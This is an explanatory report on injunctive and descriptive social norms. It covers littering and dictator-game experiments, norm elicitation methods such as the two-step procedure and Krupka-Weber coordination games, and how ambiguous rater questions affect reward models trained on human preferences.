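# Asking human raters what people should do or what people do: injunctive and descriptive norms in AI training

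## Two kinds of social norm and how rater judgments train AI

Social norms are a group's informal standards and habits. Social psychologists divide them into injunctive norms, which are what members of a group jointly think people should or should not do, and descriptive norms, which are what members commonly do. The two usually agree, since people mostly do what they approve of, but they can differ. In a parking garage where most drivers drop unwanted handbills on the floor, the same drivers may well say that nobody should litter.

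The distinction matters for AI because developers train their systems on human judgments. They pay people, called raters or annotators, to say which of two chatbot replies is better or whether a post is offensive. Such questions can leave unclear whether raters should report what is right or what is usual, and whether they should give their own opinion or the one they think most people hold. A label records only the answer, so nobody can tell afterwards how the rater interpreted the question.

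### The littering experiments

The usual definitions go back to *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, by the social psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990). They defined injunctive norms as what most others approve or disapprove of, and descriptive norms as what most others do, and argued that the two influence people for different reasons. People follow descriptive norms because common behaviour is evidence of what works: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." They follow injunctive norms because other people may reward or punish them. The "focus" in the title refers to the further claim that a norm guides behaviour mainly when something has drawn a person's attention to it, so someone who knows both norms would be expected to act on whichever one has their attention.

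Their first experiment took place in a hospital parking garage. The experimenters either littered the floor heavily or cleaned it, and they tucked a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car. As visitors walked from the lift to their cars, an accomplice came towards them. Half the time the accomplice dropped a similar handbill on the floor in plain view; otherwise the accomplice simply walked past. The area had no bins, so drivers had to take the handbill into the car or throw it on the ground. These are the shares of the 139 visitors who threw it on the ground:

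| | Clean floor | Littered floor |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplice walked past | 14% | 32% |
| Accomplice dropped a handbill | 6% | 54% |

Overall, 41% littered on the dirty floor and 11% on the clean one. When people saw someone litter, the gap widened, as littering rose from 32% to 54% on the dirty floor and fell from 14% to 6% on the clean one. Simple imitation does not explain this pattern, because it should have raised littering on both floors, but neither change was statistically significant by itself. A later experiment in the series, with 484 residents of a women's dormitory, gave firmer results. On a clean floor, 10.7% dropped a flier, compared with 3.6% when a single piece of watermelon rind lay on it. A 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues, described in FORRT's teaching text *Social Norms*, has since challenged that part of the theory. Dirty surroundings again affected littering,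 but even one piece of litter could lead people to add more.

So far only the descriptive norm had varied. An accident suggested a way to set it against the injunctive norm. One windy day, the planted litter blew into a neat line against a garage wall, as if someone had swept it there, and almost nobody littered after the accomplice dropped a handbill. Cialdini and his co-authors returned to the garage and compared how 127 visitors behaved amid scattered litter or the same litter swept into three piles. The piles suggested both that many people littered there and that somebody disapproved. When the accomplice dropped a handbill, 45% of visitors littered amid the scattered litter and 18% amid the piles. When the accomplice only walked past, the figures were 33% and 29%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

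In a follow-up, *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, drawing people's attention to the injunctive norm reduced littering in both clean and dirty surroundings, while drawing attention to the descriptive norm had a much less general effect. A weakness of the 1990 experiments is that the researchers watched drivers from a distance and could not check what they were thinking about. The researchers conceded that a lone piece of litter might remind people of disapproval rather than of what others do.

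If a dropped handbill can change which norm a driver acts on, the wording of a question could change which norm a rater reports. The littering studies make this plausible but do not test it, because they measured people's behavior without asking them any questions.

### When a rule counts as a social norm

Most people brush their teeth and think people should, but it would be odd to say they do it because of a social norm, since they would keep brushing whatever their neighbours did or thought. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses this example in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, to argue that a norm is more than a common habit. A norm is also more than an opinion that many people happen to share. In *Experimental methods*, a review of how economists measure norms, Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) find that most definitions of injunctive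 norms include the group's joint recognition of the standard. They also report Bicchieri's objection that the phrase "shared understandings" does not distinguish a norm from a widespread personal belief.

Her own answer is that people follow a social norm conditionally. Take a rule *R* for situations of type *S* in a population *P*. The rule is a social norm if a large enough part of *P* meets two conditions:

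- Each person knows that *R* exists and that it applies in *S*.
- Each person prefers to follow *R* in *S*, provided that he or she (a) believes that enough of *P* follows it, and (b) believes that enough of *P* expects him or her to follow it. For some people (b) is sufficient only if the others may also reward or punish them.

Belief (a) is an empirical expectation, and belief (b) is a normative expectation. Here, what a person "prefers" is what they would choose, all things considered, which can differ from what they like. How many others are "enough" varies from person to person.

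Under this definition, a norm can exist even when few people follow it. Suppose a driver is willing to carry a handbill home as long as he believes that other drivers do so and that they think everyone should. If the floor is filthy, he no longer believes that others do so, and he litters. The norm against littering still exists, because he would comply again on a clean floor. Bicchieri gives the more extreme example of the Ik, a starving people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied. They repaired their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and so put them in debt. Nobody saw them return favours, but the norm of returning favours explains why they worked at night.

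Bicchieri points out that the word "expects" in (b) has two readings. Other people may predict that I will follow the rule, because I always have, or they may think I am obliged to follow it. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of her later book *Norms in the Wild*, she chooses the second reading and defines a normative expectation as a belief about what other people believe one ought to do. A question about what people "expect" from a chatbot is ambiguous in the same way.

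Bicchieri also uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly than most researchers, as she warns her readers. For her, the term covers only behaviour that people prefer on condition that others do it too, such as wearing this year's fashionable shoes. She calls carrying an umbrella in the rain a custom, because people would do it even if others did not. This report uses the wider, more usual sense, in which a descriptive norm is whatever members of a group commonly do.

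### Four questions to put to a rater

*Diagnosing Norms* sorts beliefs by whether they are normative and by whether they are about other people's conduct and opinions. The grid below uses the same scheme, with a small change, to sort the questions that a researcher or developer can ask. Bicchieri's box for beliefs that are neither normative nor social holds facts about the world in general, and the grid replaces it with a question about the rater's own conduct. The answers are those of one driver in the garage where most people litter.

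| | What people do ("is") | What people should do ("ought") |
|---|---|---|
| The rater answers for herself | What would you do? *"I would probably drop the handbill."* | What should one do? *"One should take it home."* |
| The rater predicts others | What do others do? *"Most people drop it."* | What do others think one should do? *"Most people think one should take it home."* |

Two of the driver's answers favour dropping the handbill and two favour keeping it, but they do not contradict each other. Her view of what one should do is a personal normative belief. Of her answers about other people, the one in the left column is an empirical expectation and the one in the right column is a normative expectation. The sections below use this grid to classify each measuring method and rater question.

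Answers in the same column can also differ. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which all the Oregon landlords questioned were willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords were. Her example for the "ought" column is the veil. Many women who wear one may dislike it and may not think that women ought to wear it, yet believe that the people around them think they ought to. Researchers would need to ask about both the women's own views and their community's to learn that the women dislike the custom and feel pressure to follow it.

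The bottom row lists beliefs, which can be wrong. In the 1990 garage experiment, the experimenters littered the floor themselves, and 59% of the visitors who walked through the littered garage kept their handbills. A driver who concluded from the floor that most people litter there had a false empirical expectation. In a set of training slides, Bicchieri (2016) therefore measures empirical expectations in two steps, first recording what people do and then asking what they believe people do.

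Normative expectations are harder to check, because nobody can see what other people think one should do. Nathan Lloyd and Peter Lewis make this point in a workshop volume, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), *ToM4AI 2025*, and list the ways people infer these expectations. People listen to what others say, watch who gets punished, or notice that a behaviour is regular and assume that the group must require it. In the last case, they infer what people should do from what people do. A rater who has no direct knowledge of what a community approves of may do the same, and nobody could tell this from the label alone.

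Field researchers already ask the same people both "ought" questions. ALIGN's *Specific instruments to measure social norms* describes a survey in which adolescents in Haryana, India, were asked whether they thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, and then what they believed people in their village or community thought. Economists also pay participants for correct guesses about others or for giving the same rating as others do.

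### From a rater's choice to a trained model

In the common form of feedback training, a language model produces two outputs, A and B, for the same request, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every output a numerical score *r*. The scores relate to the choices through one formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

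Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. It depends only on the difference between the two scores. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A scores one point higher, and about 0.88 when A scores two points higher. The developer adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, then trains the main model to produce outputs that score highly.

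The formula has no term for the question that a rater was answering. For example, a user finds a flier on the windscreen, sees no bin and asks a chatbot what to do with it. Reply A is to take it home, and reply B is to drop it, as everyone there does. A hundred raters are asked to choose the better reply, and all agree that A is right and that B is what people do. Seventy take "better" to mean the right thing to do and choose A, while thirty take it to mean the more realistic answer and choose B. The best-fitting difference in scores is then the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85.

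Another hundred raters might all judge what is right, with thirty of them seeing nothing wrong with littering. They would also split 70 to 30, and the reward model would again put A ahead by 0.85. Everyone in the first group agreed about littering, whereas almost a third of the second group dissented. Hiring more raters would make the 0.85 more precise but would not clarify what it measures.

A system can represent injunctive and descriptive norms separately if it is designed to, whereas a single reward score has to represent both at once. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that learns norms from plain sentences and stores each in a record with separate entries for evaluation and prevalence. The evaluation entry records whether an act is obligatory, optional or impermissible, and the prevalence entry records how often people do it,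 on a scale from "never" to "continuously". "You should share with others" fills the evaluation entry, and "People often run in the park" fills the prevalence entry. The system can therefore record cheating as both impermissible and frequent, which is how Olson and Forbus think most people see it.

### "Descriptive" in machine learning

Papers on data labelling use the word "descriptive" in two further senses, and neither has to do with what people commonly do.

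*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) uses "descriptive" for labels of fact. In one of their tasks, some raters looked at photographs of clothing and said whether certain features were present, such as high skin exposure. The researchers then used a mechanical rule to work out from these answers whether the outfit broke a dress code, and called the results "descriptive" labels. Other raters read the dress code and said directly whether the outfit broke it, which produced "normative" labels. This report uses "feature label" for an answer about whether a stated feature is present, and "violation label" for a direct answer about whether something breaks a rule. A violation label does not have to express an injunctive norm, because a rater can judge that a dog breaks a building's pet code and still think the code is silly.

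*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) uses "descriptive" to refer to the instructions that raters receive. Descriptive instructions invite raters to give their own opinions, so that the data capture the range of views among them. An example is "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The paper contrasts these with "prescriptive" instructions, which tell raters to set their opinions aside and apply written guidelines, as in "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" This report calls the two kinds own-view instructions and guideline instructions below.

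The two papers can therefore use "descriptive" for opposite things. Balagopalan and colleagues reserve it for questions about facts, as distinct from judgments that a rule was broken, while Röttger and colleagues use it for a question that asks for the rater's personal judgment. Below, "descriptive" refers to what members of a group commonly do, except in the names of those papers' categories.

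## Asking raters for their own view and then for their guess about others

A researcher who wants both answers in the "ought" column of the grid can put two questions to the same people. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, introduced the standard procedure. They built it around the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. As Charness and colleagues describe it, the procedure has two steps:

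1. Participants read about the game and answer yes or no: should the dictator split the money about equally? They earn nothing for this answer.
2. Participants guess how many of the others answered yes. They earn money if the guess matches the actual number.

Step one measures a personal normative belief, and step two measures a normative expectation. Suppose 80 of 100 drivers say in step one that people should take an unwanted handbill home. A driver who guesses 80 in step two earns the bonus, even if she sees nothing wrong with littering.

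Nobody can check whether a rater's stated opinion is sincere, so researchers can pay for accuracy only in step two. They check each guess by counting what the other raters said in step one.

Paying people for correct guesses seems to make them guess more carefully. In *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, Plaß repeated the exercise online with participants in the UK and paid only some of them for correctly naming the most common answer. Their guesses matched the majority's answer significantly more often than the other participants' guesses did.

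The researcher measures empirical expectations by asking people to guess what others do rather than what others think. Some people play the game, the researcher counts how many split the money about equally, and other people earn a bonus for guessing that count. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, consider descriptive norms more straightforward to measure than injunctive ones. The count comes from what players did with real money, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone reports their opinions honestly.

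The same person can give very different answers to the two kinds of guess. Kölle and Quercia studied a public goods game, in which each player decides how much of her money to put into a pot that benefits the whole group. When players could not be sure what the others would do, they believed contributing everything was most appropriate but expected others to contribute only half. Their normative expectations did not predict average behaviour.

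### Dictators who received conflicting information

Bicchieri and Xiao wanted to know which of the two expectations people act on, so they gave dictators information about other dictators before they decided how to divide the money. Some read that most others had been fair, giving at least 40% of the money, or that most had been selfish, giving 20% or less. Some read instead how most others thought a dictator should divide the money, with the same two cut-offs. A further group received both kinds of information, and learned either that most people approved of fair splits but made selfish ones, or that most people made fair splits but approved of selfish ones.

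Plaß closely followed the original menu of choices and offered dictators seven splits, which gave the receiver 10, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 or 90% of the money, so dictators could not keep everything. Leaving out 30% keeps a clear gap between selfish and fair splits.

In *Dictator Game Giving* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2014), more dictators split the money fairly after reading that fairness was common than after reading that selfishness was common. Information about what others approved of, presented alone, had the same effect. When the two kinds of information conflicted, the share of fair splits did not differ between the condition where fairness was common and the one where it was approved of. If dictators had cared about only one kind of information, fair splits should have been more frequent when that kind favoured fairness, so the result suggests that both mattered about equally.

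A second analysis in *Do the Right Thing* gave a different answer. It used the beliefs that dictators reported, since a dictator can read a message without believing it. When the two expectations conflicted, what dictators expected others to give significantly predicted how much they themselves gave. After controlling for this, their beliefs about what others thought one ought to do made no significant difference.

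The paper's subtitle, "but only if others do so", rests on this second result, which is weaker evidence because the experimenters chose which message each dictator received but could not control what the dictator then believed. A generous person may assume that others are generous too, and her belief would then predict her gift without causing it.

Raihani and McAuliffe also point out that the experiment had no group without any information, and that it counted only fair splits. A dictator who read that most people give 20% and then gave 20% had followed the norm, but the analysis recorded her as unfair. In August 2014 they ran their own version on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 2,400 American workers, half of them as dictators with $1 to divide. Dictators saw one of these sentences:

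- Most dictators give $0.20 (or $0.50) or more.
- It is suggested that the dictator give $0.20 (or $0.50) or more.
- Most people on the site are at least 20 (or less than 50) years old. These two sentences served as controls.

The "suggested" wording made dictators more likely to give at least the stated amount, but the "most give" wording had no clear effect. Across both wordings, 69.1% gave at least $0.20 when the sentence named $0.20, and 55.6% gave at least $0.50 when it named $0.50.

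This experiment did not test quite the same thing as Bicchieri and Xiao's, so its result may not contradict their second one, even though it looks like the reverse. The phrase "It is suggested" doesn't specify who is suggesting. A worker could easily read it as a request from the researchers, who were paying her, and it gives no information about what other players approve of. Dictators also knew that the receiver would see the sentence. Differences of about ten points in this experiment may also be noise. In the control groups, 48.4% of dictators who read about workers being at least 20 years old gave half or more, compared with 37.7% of those who read about workers being under 50, and nothing in a sentence about age explains a gap of that size.

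The two experiments therefore do not settle which expectation influences conduct more. Researchers still have reason to measure both, because each kind of information changed how much dictators gave in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment.

### Spreading ten points over the possible answers

A single guess doesn't show how divided a rater thinks the group is. Take a public goods game in which each player can contribute between 0 and 4 tokens. One rater is certain that every player thinks people should contribute 2. Another believes that half the players would say 0 and half would say 4. Both would answer 2 if a researcher asked for the average.

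Charness and colleagues describe a method that tells these raters apart, published in 2023 by one of them, Eugen Dimant. One group of participants says what one should do in the game and also plays it. A second group reads about the game and spreads 10 points over the five possible contributions, giving more points to a contribution the more likely they think it is that an earlier participant said one should make it. They spread another 10 points according to what they think earlier participants actually contributed, and they state from 0 to 100% how confident they are. Because the normative and empirical expectations are on the same scale, the researcher can compare them for each contribution.

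The payment follows a quadratic scoring rule:

Q = a + 2b·p<sub>j</sub> − b·Σ(p<sub>i</sub>²)

p<sub>i</sub> is the share of points the rater put on answer *i*, and p<sub>j</sub> is the share on the answer that turns out to be true. The constants a and b set the size of the payment. With a = b = 0.5, raters earn between $0 and $1, and the rule becomes Q = 0.5 + p<sub>j</sub> − 0.5·Σ(p<sub>i</sub>²).

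Suppose a rater puts 7 of her 10 points on answer A and the other 3 on answer B. The squared shares add up to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and half of that is 0.29. If A is true, she earns 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.29 = $0.91. If B is true, she earns 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.29 = $0.51. If a third answer is true, she earns 0.5 + 0 − 0.29 = $0.21.

The rule is designed so that raters do best by reporting what they believe. The table compares three ways of placing the points for a rater who thinks A is 70% likely to be true and B 30% likely.

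| Points on A and B | Payment if A is true | Payment if B is true | Average payment she can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |
| 7 and 3 | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 5 and 5 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |

This holds for any set of beliefs. If q<sub>i</sub> is the probability the rater privately gives to answer *i*, her average payment is 0.5 + 0.5·Σ(q<sub>i</sub>²) − 0.5·Σ(p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>)². Her points affect only the last term, which is zero when they match her beliefs exactly and otherwise lowers her payment.

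The argument assumes that she cares only about her average payment. If she dislikes risk, she may prefer the certain $0.75 in the bottom row to a gamble between $0.91 and $0.51. Her points would then suggest that she sees the group as evenly split, even though she believes A is much more common. Raters may also hedge across tasks by offsetting a bold guess in one with a cautious guess in the next. To limit this, the researcher pays for only one decision, drawn at random.

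What the points mean also depends on what counts as "true". If payment depends on the answer of one earlier participant drawn at random, a rater who is sure that 70% of earlier participants chose A should put 7 points on A. If it depends on the most common answer, the same rater should put all 10 on A, and her points would show only how sure she is about the majority. So a researcher who wants to know how divided raters think a group is has to base payment on a randomly drawn answer and explain this clearly.

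Dimant found that the beliefs people reported this way were strongly related to behaviour in the experiment. This is good evidence that the points reflect something people act on, but it does not show whether the beliefs are correct. Charness and colleagues add that the rule works poorly when nobody can verify the true answer. They conclude that it works well for guesses about behaviour, but that for injunctive norms it measures only beliefs about the norm.

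### Problems with the first answer

Raters' guesses about other people's opinions have to be checked against opinions collected earlier. If people misreport their own views when first asked, the guesses will be checked against wrong answers.

One reason to misreport is social desirability bias, the tendency to report attitudes or behaviour that make one look better to others. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) call it a pervasive threat to survey and experimental data in *The Social Desirability Atlas*. When people misreport, the payment rewards predicting what they say rather than what they think. Of the 80 drivers who said that one should take the handbill home, perhaps 30 privately see nothing wrong with dropping it. A driver who guesses 50 has judged her neighbours' opinions correctly but earns nothing. She would have earned the bonus if she had realised that people would lie, and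 guessed 80 instead.

Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022) tried to provoke this bias in *Measuring Norms*. Some respondents in their experiments faced the threat of a sanction from third-party monitors, which gave them a reason to misstate what they thought about a version of the dictator game. The effect was small and not statistically significant. Exploratory results suggested that it matters whether respondents know they have something to gain by misreporting. The bias can distort step two as well only if participants also realise that the others had the same reason to lie.

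This is reassuring for questions about sharing small sums of money. It is less so for questions about sex, religion or politics, where people already know, without an experimenter telling them, that an honest answer could harm them. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, likewise warn that unpaid answers may be more open to the bias when norms are controversial. A developer who asks raters whether a chatbot should criticise a religion faces this problem, particularly if the raters think their employer will read the answers.

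A question can also make a norm appear where none exists. Suppose drivers must choose one place where a person should put a clean handbill: the passenger seat, the door pocket or the glove compartment. Nobody cares which, but most people pick the passenger seat and correctly guess that others will too. The data would then show a shared normative expectation even though all the actions are morally neutral, which Charness and colleagues call a false positive. Letting raters spread 10 points across the options does not remove the problem, because a rater who finds all three places equally acceptable still has to put her points somewhere, and the points cannot show whether she approves or disapproves of any of them.

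It helps to let people judge each action separately. In one later version of the two-step method, participants could mark none, one or several of three actions as fair. In another, they rated an action on a four-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. If drivers rate all three places "very appropriate", the researcher can see that no rule favours the passenger seat.

Researchers have asked what is "fair", what one "should" do and what is "appropriate", and Charness and colleagues warn that the choice of word also shapes which norm a study finds. In their example, a situation has both an equality norm, under which everyone gets or gives the same, and an equity norm, under which shares depend on people's circumstances or contributions. The word "fair" may draw attention to equity even among people who know both norms could apply. Two studies could then report different norms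 for the same group just because one asked about fairness and the other about appropriateness.

Adding questions can change the answers to others. Plaß asked some participants only about a fair split and others about both a fair and a low one. The extra "ought" questions didn't change participants' views on fair splits or their guesses about others' views, but they raised participants' expectation that other dictators had in fact given a fair share. Whether she asked about norms before or after participants divided the money made no significant difference to what they gave. Cialdini's focus theory would suggest that asking beforehand draws attention to the norm and makes people more generous, and some earlier experiments had found such effects.

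### When most people misjudge what most people think

Now suppose all 80 drivers were sincere, but the average guess in step two is only 50. Most drivers disapprove of littering but wrongly believe that half of the others do not mind it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. In the extreme case that Görges and Nosenzo describe, people believe that others endorse an action that nobody personally endorses. The mistake can last a long time because people see a littered floor every day but seldom hear what their neighbours think of it.

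The best-known recent case comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands have traditionally had the final say on whether their wives take a job. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott asked young married men for their own view and paid them for accurate guesses about other men's views. The large majority privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many others did. Men who were told the true level of support became more willing to help their wives look for work. This is strong evidence that the mistaken guesses mattered, because the researchers corrected the guesses without trying to change the men's own opinion of women working.

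A gap between the two steps may arise because people misjudge each other or because they misreport their own views. Plaß found that participants rated a fair split as more appropriate than they thought others did. They may have underestimated other people's sense of fairness, or they may have exaggerated their own in the unpaid first step, in which case their guesses about what others really think could be quite accurate. Researchers need a separate check on honesty to tell which explanation is right. For the Saudi study, Charness and colleagues report that social desirability bias was unlikely to be a problem.

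Without a financial incentive, a rater who is asked what most people think may simply repeat her own opinion. Reitmann, Mahé and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring social norms*, also asked about women working and offered half of their sample money when asking about perceived norms. Both men and women distinguished their own beliefs from what they thought others believed only when they were offered money.

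Researchers disagree about what step two measures when most people are mistaken about others' views. Charness and colleagues write that it would fail to reveal an accurate norm. Görges and Nosenzo treat injunctive norms as beliefs about what others approve of, so a person's own view is not necessarily relevant. For them, a false belief held by nearly everyone can still be the norm that people follow. The example of the Saudi husbands supports both positions. Their own answers are the better measure of whether Saudi men approve of women working, since their guesses would give a figure that is too low. But the guesses are needed to explain why so few of these men encourage their wives to take a job, because the men were responding to disapproval that they imagined.

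A developer faces the same choice when raters predict what other people would approve of. Averaging the predictions does not correct a mistake that most raters share. A developer who wants to learn what a group approves of is safer asking its members directly, unless they have a strong reason to hide their views.

It also matters whose answers the guesses are checked against. In Bicchieri and Xiao's procedure, people earn money for correctly predicting the other participants' answers. A developer who used it with hired raters would learn what those raters believe about one another, which may be a poor guide to what the chatbot's users think. To pay for accurate guesses about users, the developer would first have to ask a sample of users the step-one question.

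## The coordination game that pays raters to match one another

In the two-step method, people first have to state their own opinions honestly, because the researcher checks everyone's guesses against them. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber designed a method that doesn't require people to reveal their own opinions. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), they paid participants for giving the same rating as the others in the room. Charness and colleagues describe coordination games as the most widely adopted and tested way to measure injunctive norms.

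### What a participant sees and does

Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people through three American universities and paid each of them $7 for turning up. The session opened with a practice case in which Individual A notices a wallet left on a coffee-shop table. Individual A can take it, ask the people nearby whose it is, leave it there or hand it to the manager. Participants rated each of the four actions as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate.

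The experimenter then explained that at the end of the session he would randomly draw one situation, and then one of its actions, and find the most common rating of that action in the room. Everyone who had given that rating would receive an extra $5 in Pittsburgh or $10 in Michigan.

Participants then rated the situations that counted. In the standard version of the dictator game, Individual A receives $10 and can give any whole number of dollars to a stranger, Individual B, who starts with nothing. Participants saw eleven rows, from "Give $0" to "Give $10", each showing the resulting payments to A and B, and rated every row. They did not play the game themselves.

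Krupka and Weber (2008) give the full instructions in a working paper of the same title. They define socially appropriate behaviour as what "most people agree is the 'correct' or 'ethical' thing to do", and add that an inappropriate choice might make someone else angry. They also ask participants to answer truthfully, based on their own opinions. That request fits poorly with the prize, because a participant who sees nothing wrong with taking the wallet probably cannot both follow her own opinion and try to win the money.

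### The reasons for the design

Krupka and Weber wanted to predict behaviour from norms, so they had to measure the norms separately. Some people who had just played the game might have adjusted their ratings to justify what they did, so the raters only read about the game and other people played it.

Asking about every action, not just the best one, shows how bad the alternatives are. Krupka and Weber give the example of arriving five minutes late, which is worse at a funeral than when meeting friends at a bar, although being on time is appropriate in both cases. If researchers asked only what one should do, they would get the same answer for both.

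The choice of four boxes was a compromise. With fewer, participants could not have expressed degrees of approval. With many more, they would have found it hard to match on the norm and might have looked for another way to match, such as always ticking the box at one end. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral box for a similar reason. Participants might have chosen the middle of the scale just because they expected others to, whatever they thought of the action. The drawback is that participants could not rate an action as neither appropriate nor inappropriate. Some later researchers have used six boxes or a continuous scale.

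The experimenter drew the action at the end, so any row could determine participants' pay, which gave them a reason to fill in every row carefully.

Some researchers reward each participant for matching one other person drawn at random, because this is easier to explain than matching the most common rating. Charness and colleagues consider the two rules equivalent in theory. Suppose 35% of participants tick the first box for some action, 51% the second, 10% the third and 4% the fourth. If the prize is $5 for matching the most common rating, the second box pays $5 and the others pay nothing. If it is $5 for matching a random person, the four boxes are worth $1.75, $2.55, $0.50 and $0.20 on average. A participant who knows the percentages should tick the second box under either rule.

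### Many ways to agree, and one that stands out

Suppose only two people are rating "Give $2", and each earns $5 if their ratings match. If both tick "somewhat inappropriate", neither can gain by switching alone, because their ratings would no longer match. Game theorists call such a combination of choices an equilibrium. The same is true if both tick "very appropriate", or if both tick either one of the other two boxes. Across the eleven rows, the pair could agree on any of 4<sup>11</sup>, or about 4.2 million, complete sets of ratings, and all of them would pay the same.

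The payments therefore give the participants no reason to prefer one answer to another, so they need something outside the game that each can expect the other to think of. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems by choosing an option that stands out to everyone, which he called a focal point. For example, two friends who lose each other in a parking garage and cannot phone may both walk back to their car, because each can expect the other to think of it. Later experiments confirmed that a common culture and shared experience can create focal points.

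Krupka and Weber's method assumes that a social norm works in the same way. If nearly everybody knows that people frown on keeping all the money, "very inappropriate" is the natural rating for participants to match on. The method therefore requires that people generally agree about how appropriate the action is, and that participants use that agreement, and not something else, to match each other. If people disagreed about the action, or if participants all ticked the leftmost box, the researcher would still get a full table of ratings, but the ratings would not describe a norm.

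Participants' ratings rose and fell sensibly from row to row rather than staying at one end of the scale. Participants were also fairly good at matching one another. Krupka and Weber tested two versions of the game, and in seven of the eight rows in which the dictator kept between $6 and $9, more than half of the participants gave the same rating. If they had ticked boxes at random, about a quarter would have chosen each rating.

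### Giving $2 and taking $3

In the other version, which Krupka and Weber call the bully game, each person starts with $5. Individual A can give B up to $5 or take up to $5 from B. The eleven possible outcomes are the same as in the standard game, but A reaches some of them by a different action. To finish with $8, for example, A gives $2 in the standard game and takes $3 in the bully game. Each participant rated only one version, with 107 people rating the standard game and 92 rating the bully game.

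To average the ratings, Krupka and Weber scored the four boxes −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. For giving $2, the shares of participants who ticked each box were 35%, 51%, 10% and 4%. The average is:

0.35 × (−1) + 0.51 × (−1/3) + 0.10 × (1/3) + 0.04 × 1 = −0.35 − 0.17 + 0.03 + 0.04 = −0.45

The published figure is −0.44, and the difference is due to rounding. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) repeated the task in the Netherlands and also obtained −0.44 for this action (*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*).

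For taking $3, the shares were 55%, 40%, 3% and 1%, and the average was −0.67. The most common rating moved from "somewhat inappropriate" to "very inappropriate". Anyone who ticked "somewhat inappropriate" in this row would have won the prize in the standard game but not in the bully game, although A ends up with $8 and B with $2 in both.

| A and B finish with | Standard game | Average rating | Bully game | Average rating |
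|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $9 and $1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | Take $4 | −0.83 |
| $8 and $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $7 and $3 | Give $3 | −0.16 | Take $2 | −0.38 |
| $6 and $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Give or take $0 | 0.93 |

Participants rated taking lower than giving in every row where A ended up with more than half. The gap was about 0.2 in the four middle rows and only 0.1 when A ended up with everything.

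An average can also hide disagreement. Giving away all $10 had a mildly positive average score of 0.18, but 43% of participants rated it very appropriate and 26% rated it very inappropriate, so they had no clear norm to coordinate on. Krupka and Weber suggest that some people may regard it as too generous, like an excessively expensive gift.

### Predicting what people do with real money

Krupka and Weber assume that people care about money and about acting appropriately. The value of an action *a* to a person is:

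u(a) = V(money) + g·N(a)

V(money) is how much the person choosing values the money from the action. N(a) is the action's average rating, between −1 and 1, and g is how much the person cares about that rating. Someone with g = 0 always chooses the action that pays the most.

Combined with the ratings, this formula leads to two predictions. First, more people will split the money equally in the bully game than in the standard game. Keeping $8 instead of splitting equally earns a dictator an extra $3 in both games, but it lowers the rating by 1.31 in the standard game (from 0.87 to −0.44) and by 1.60 in the bully game (from 0.93 to −0.67). Second, among people who keep more than half, a larger share will keep everything in the bully game, because keeping $10 instead of $8 lowers the rating by only 0.23 there, compared with 0.36 in the standard game.

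To test this, Krupka and Weber asked for volunteers at the end of large lectures. None of the 106 dictators had taken part in the rating task. In the standard game, each dictator received an envelope containing ten $1 bills and an empty envelope for the other person. In the bully game, each envelope contained five. The dictators went into the hallway one at a time, moved the bills between the envelopes as they chose and dropped the other person's envelope into a sealed box, so nobody could see what they had decided.

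Both predictions came true, although the evidence for the first is stronger. Leaving aside nine people who gave away more than half, 8 of 48 dictators (17%) split the money equally in the standard game and 18 of 49 (37%) did so in the bully game. Among those who kept more than half, 16 of 40 (40%) left the recipient with nothing in the standard game and 16 of 31 (52%) did so in the bully game. This second difference is statistically significant in Krupka and Weber's regression, which adjusts for class size, but not in the raw counts alone. Recipients ended up with more on average in the bully game ($3.11 compared with $2.46), even though the dictators could take their money.

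### The price of acting appropriately

The dictators' choices also show how people trade money against approval. Krupka and Weber assumed that each dollar adds the same amount, b, so that V(money) = b × money. They then looked for the values of b and g that best fitted the choices. They used a model in which the odds of choosing one action over another depend on the difference between their values of u, just as a rater's choice between two chatbot replies depends on the difference between their reward scores. The best fit was b = 0.656 and g = 1.858. For three of the actions, these weights give the following values of u:

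| The dictator keeps | Standard game | Bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 4.90 | 5.01 |
| $8 | 4.43 | 4.00 |
| $10 | 5.07 | 4.89 |

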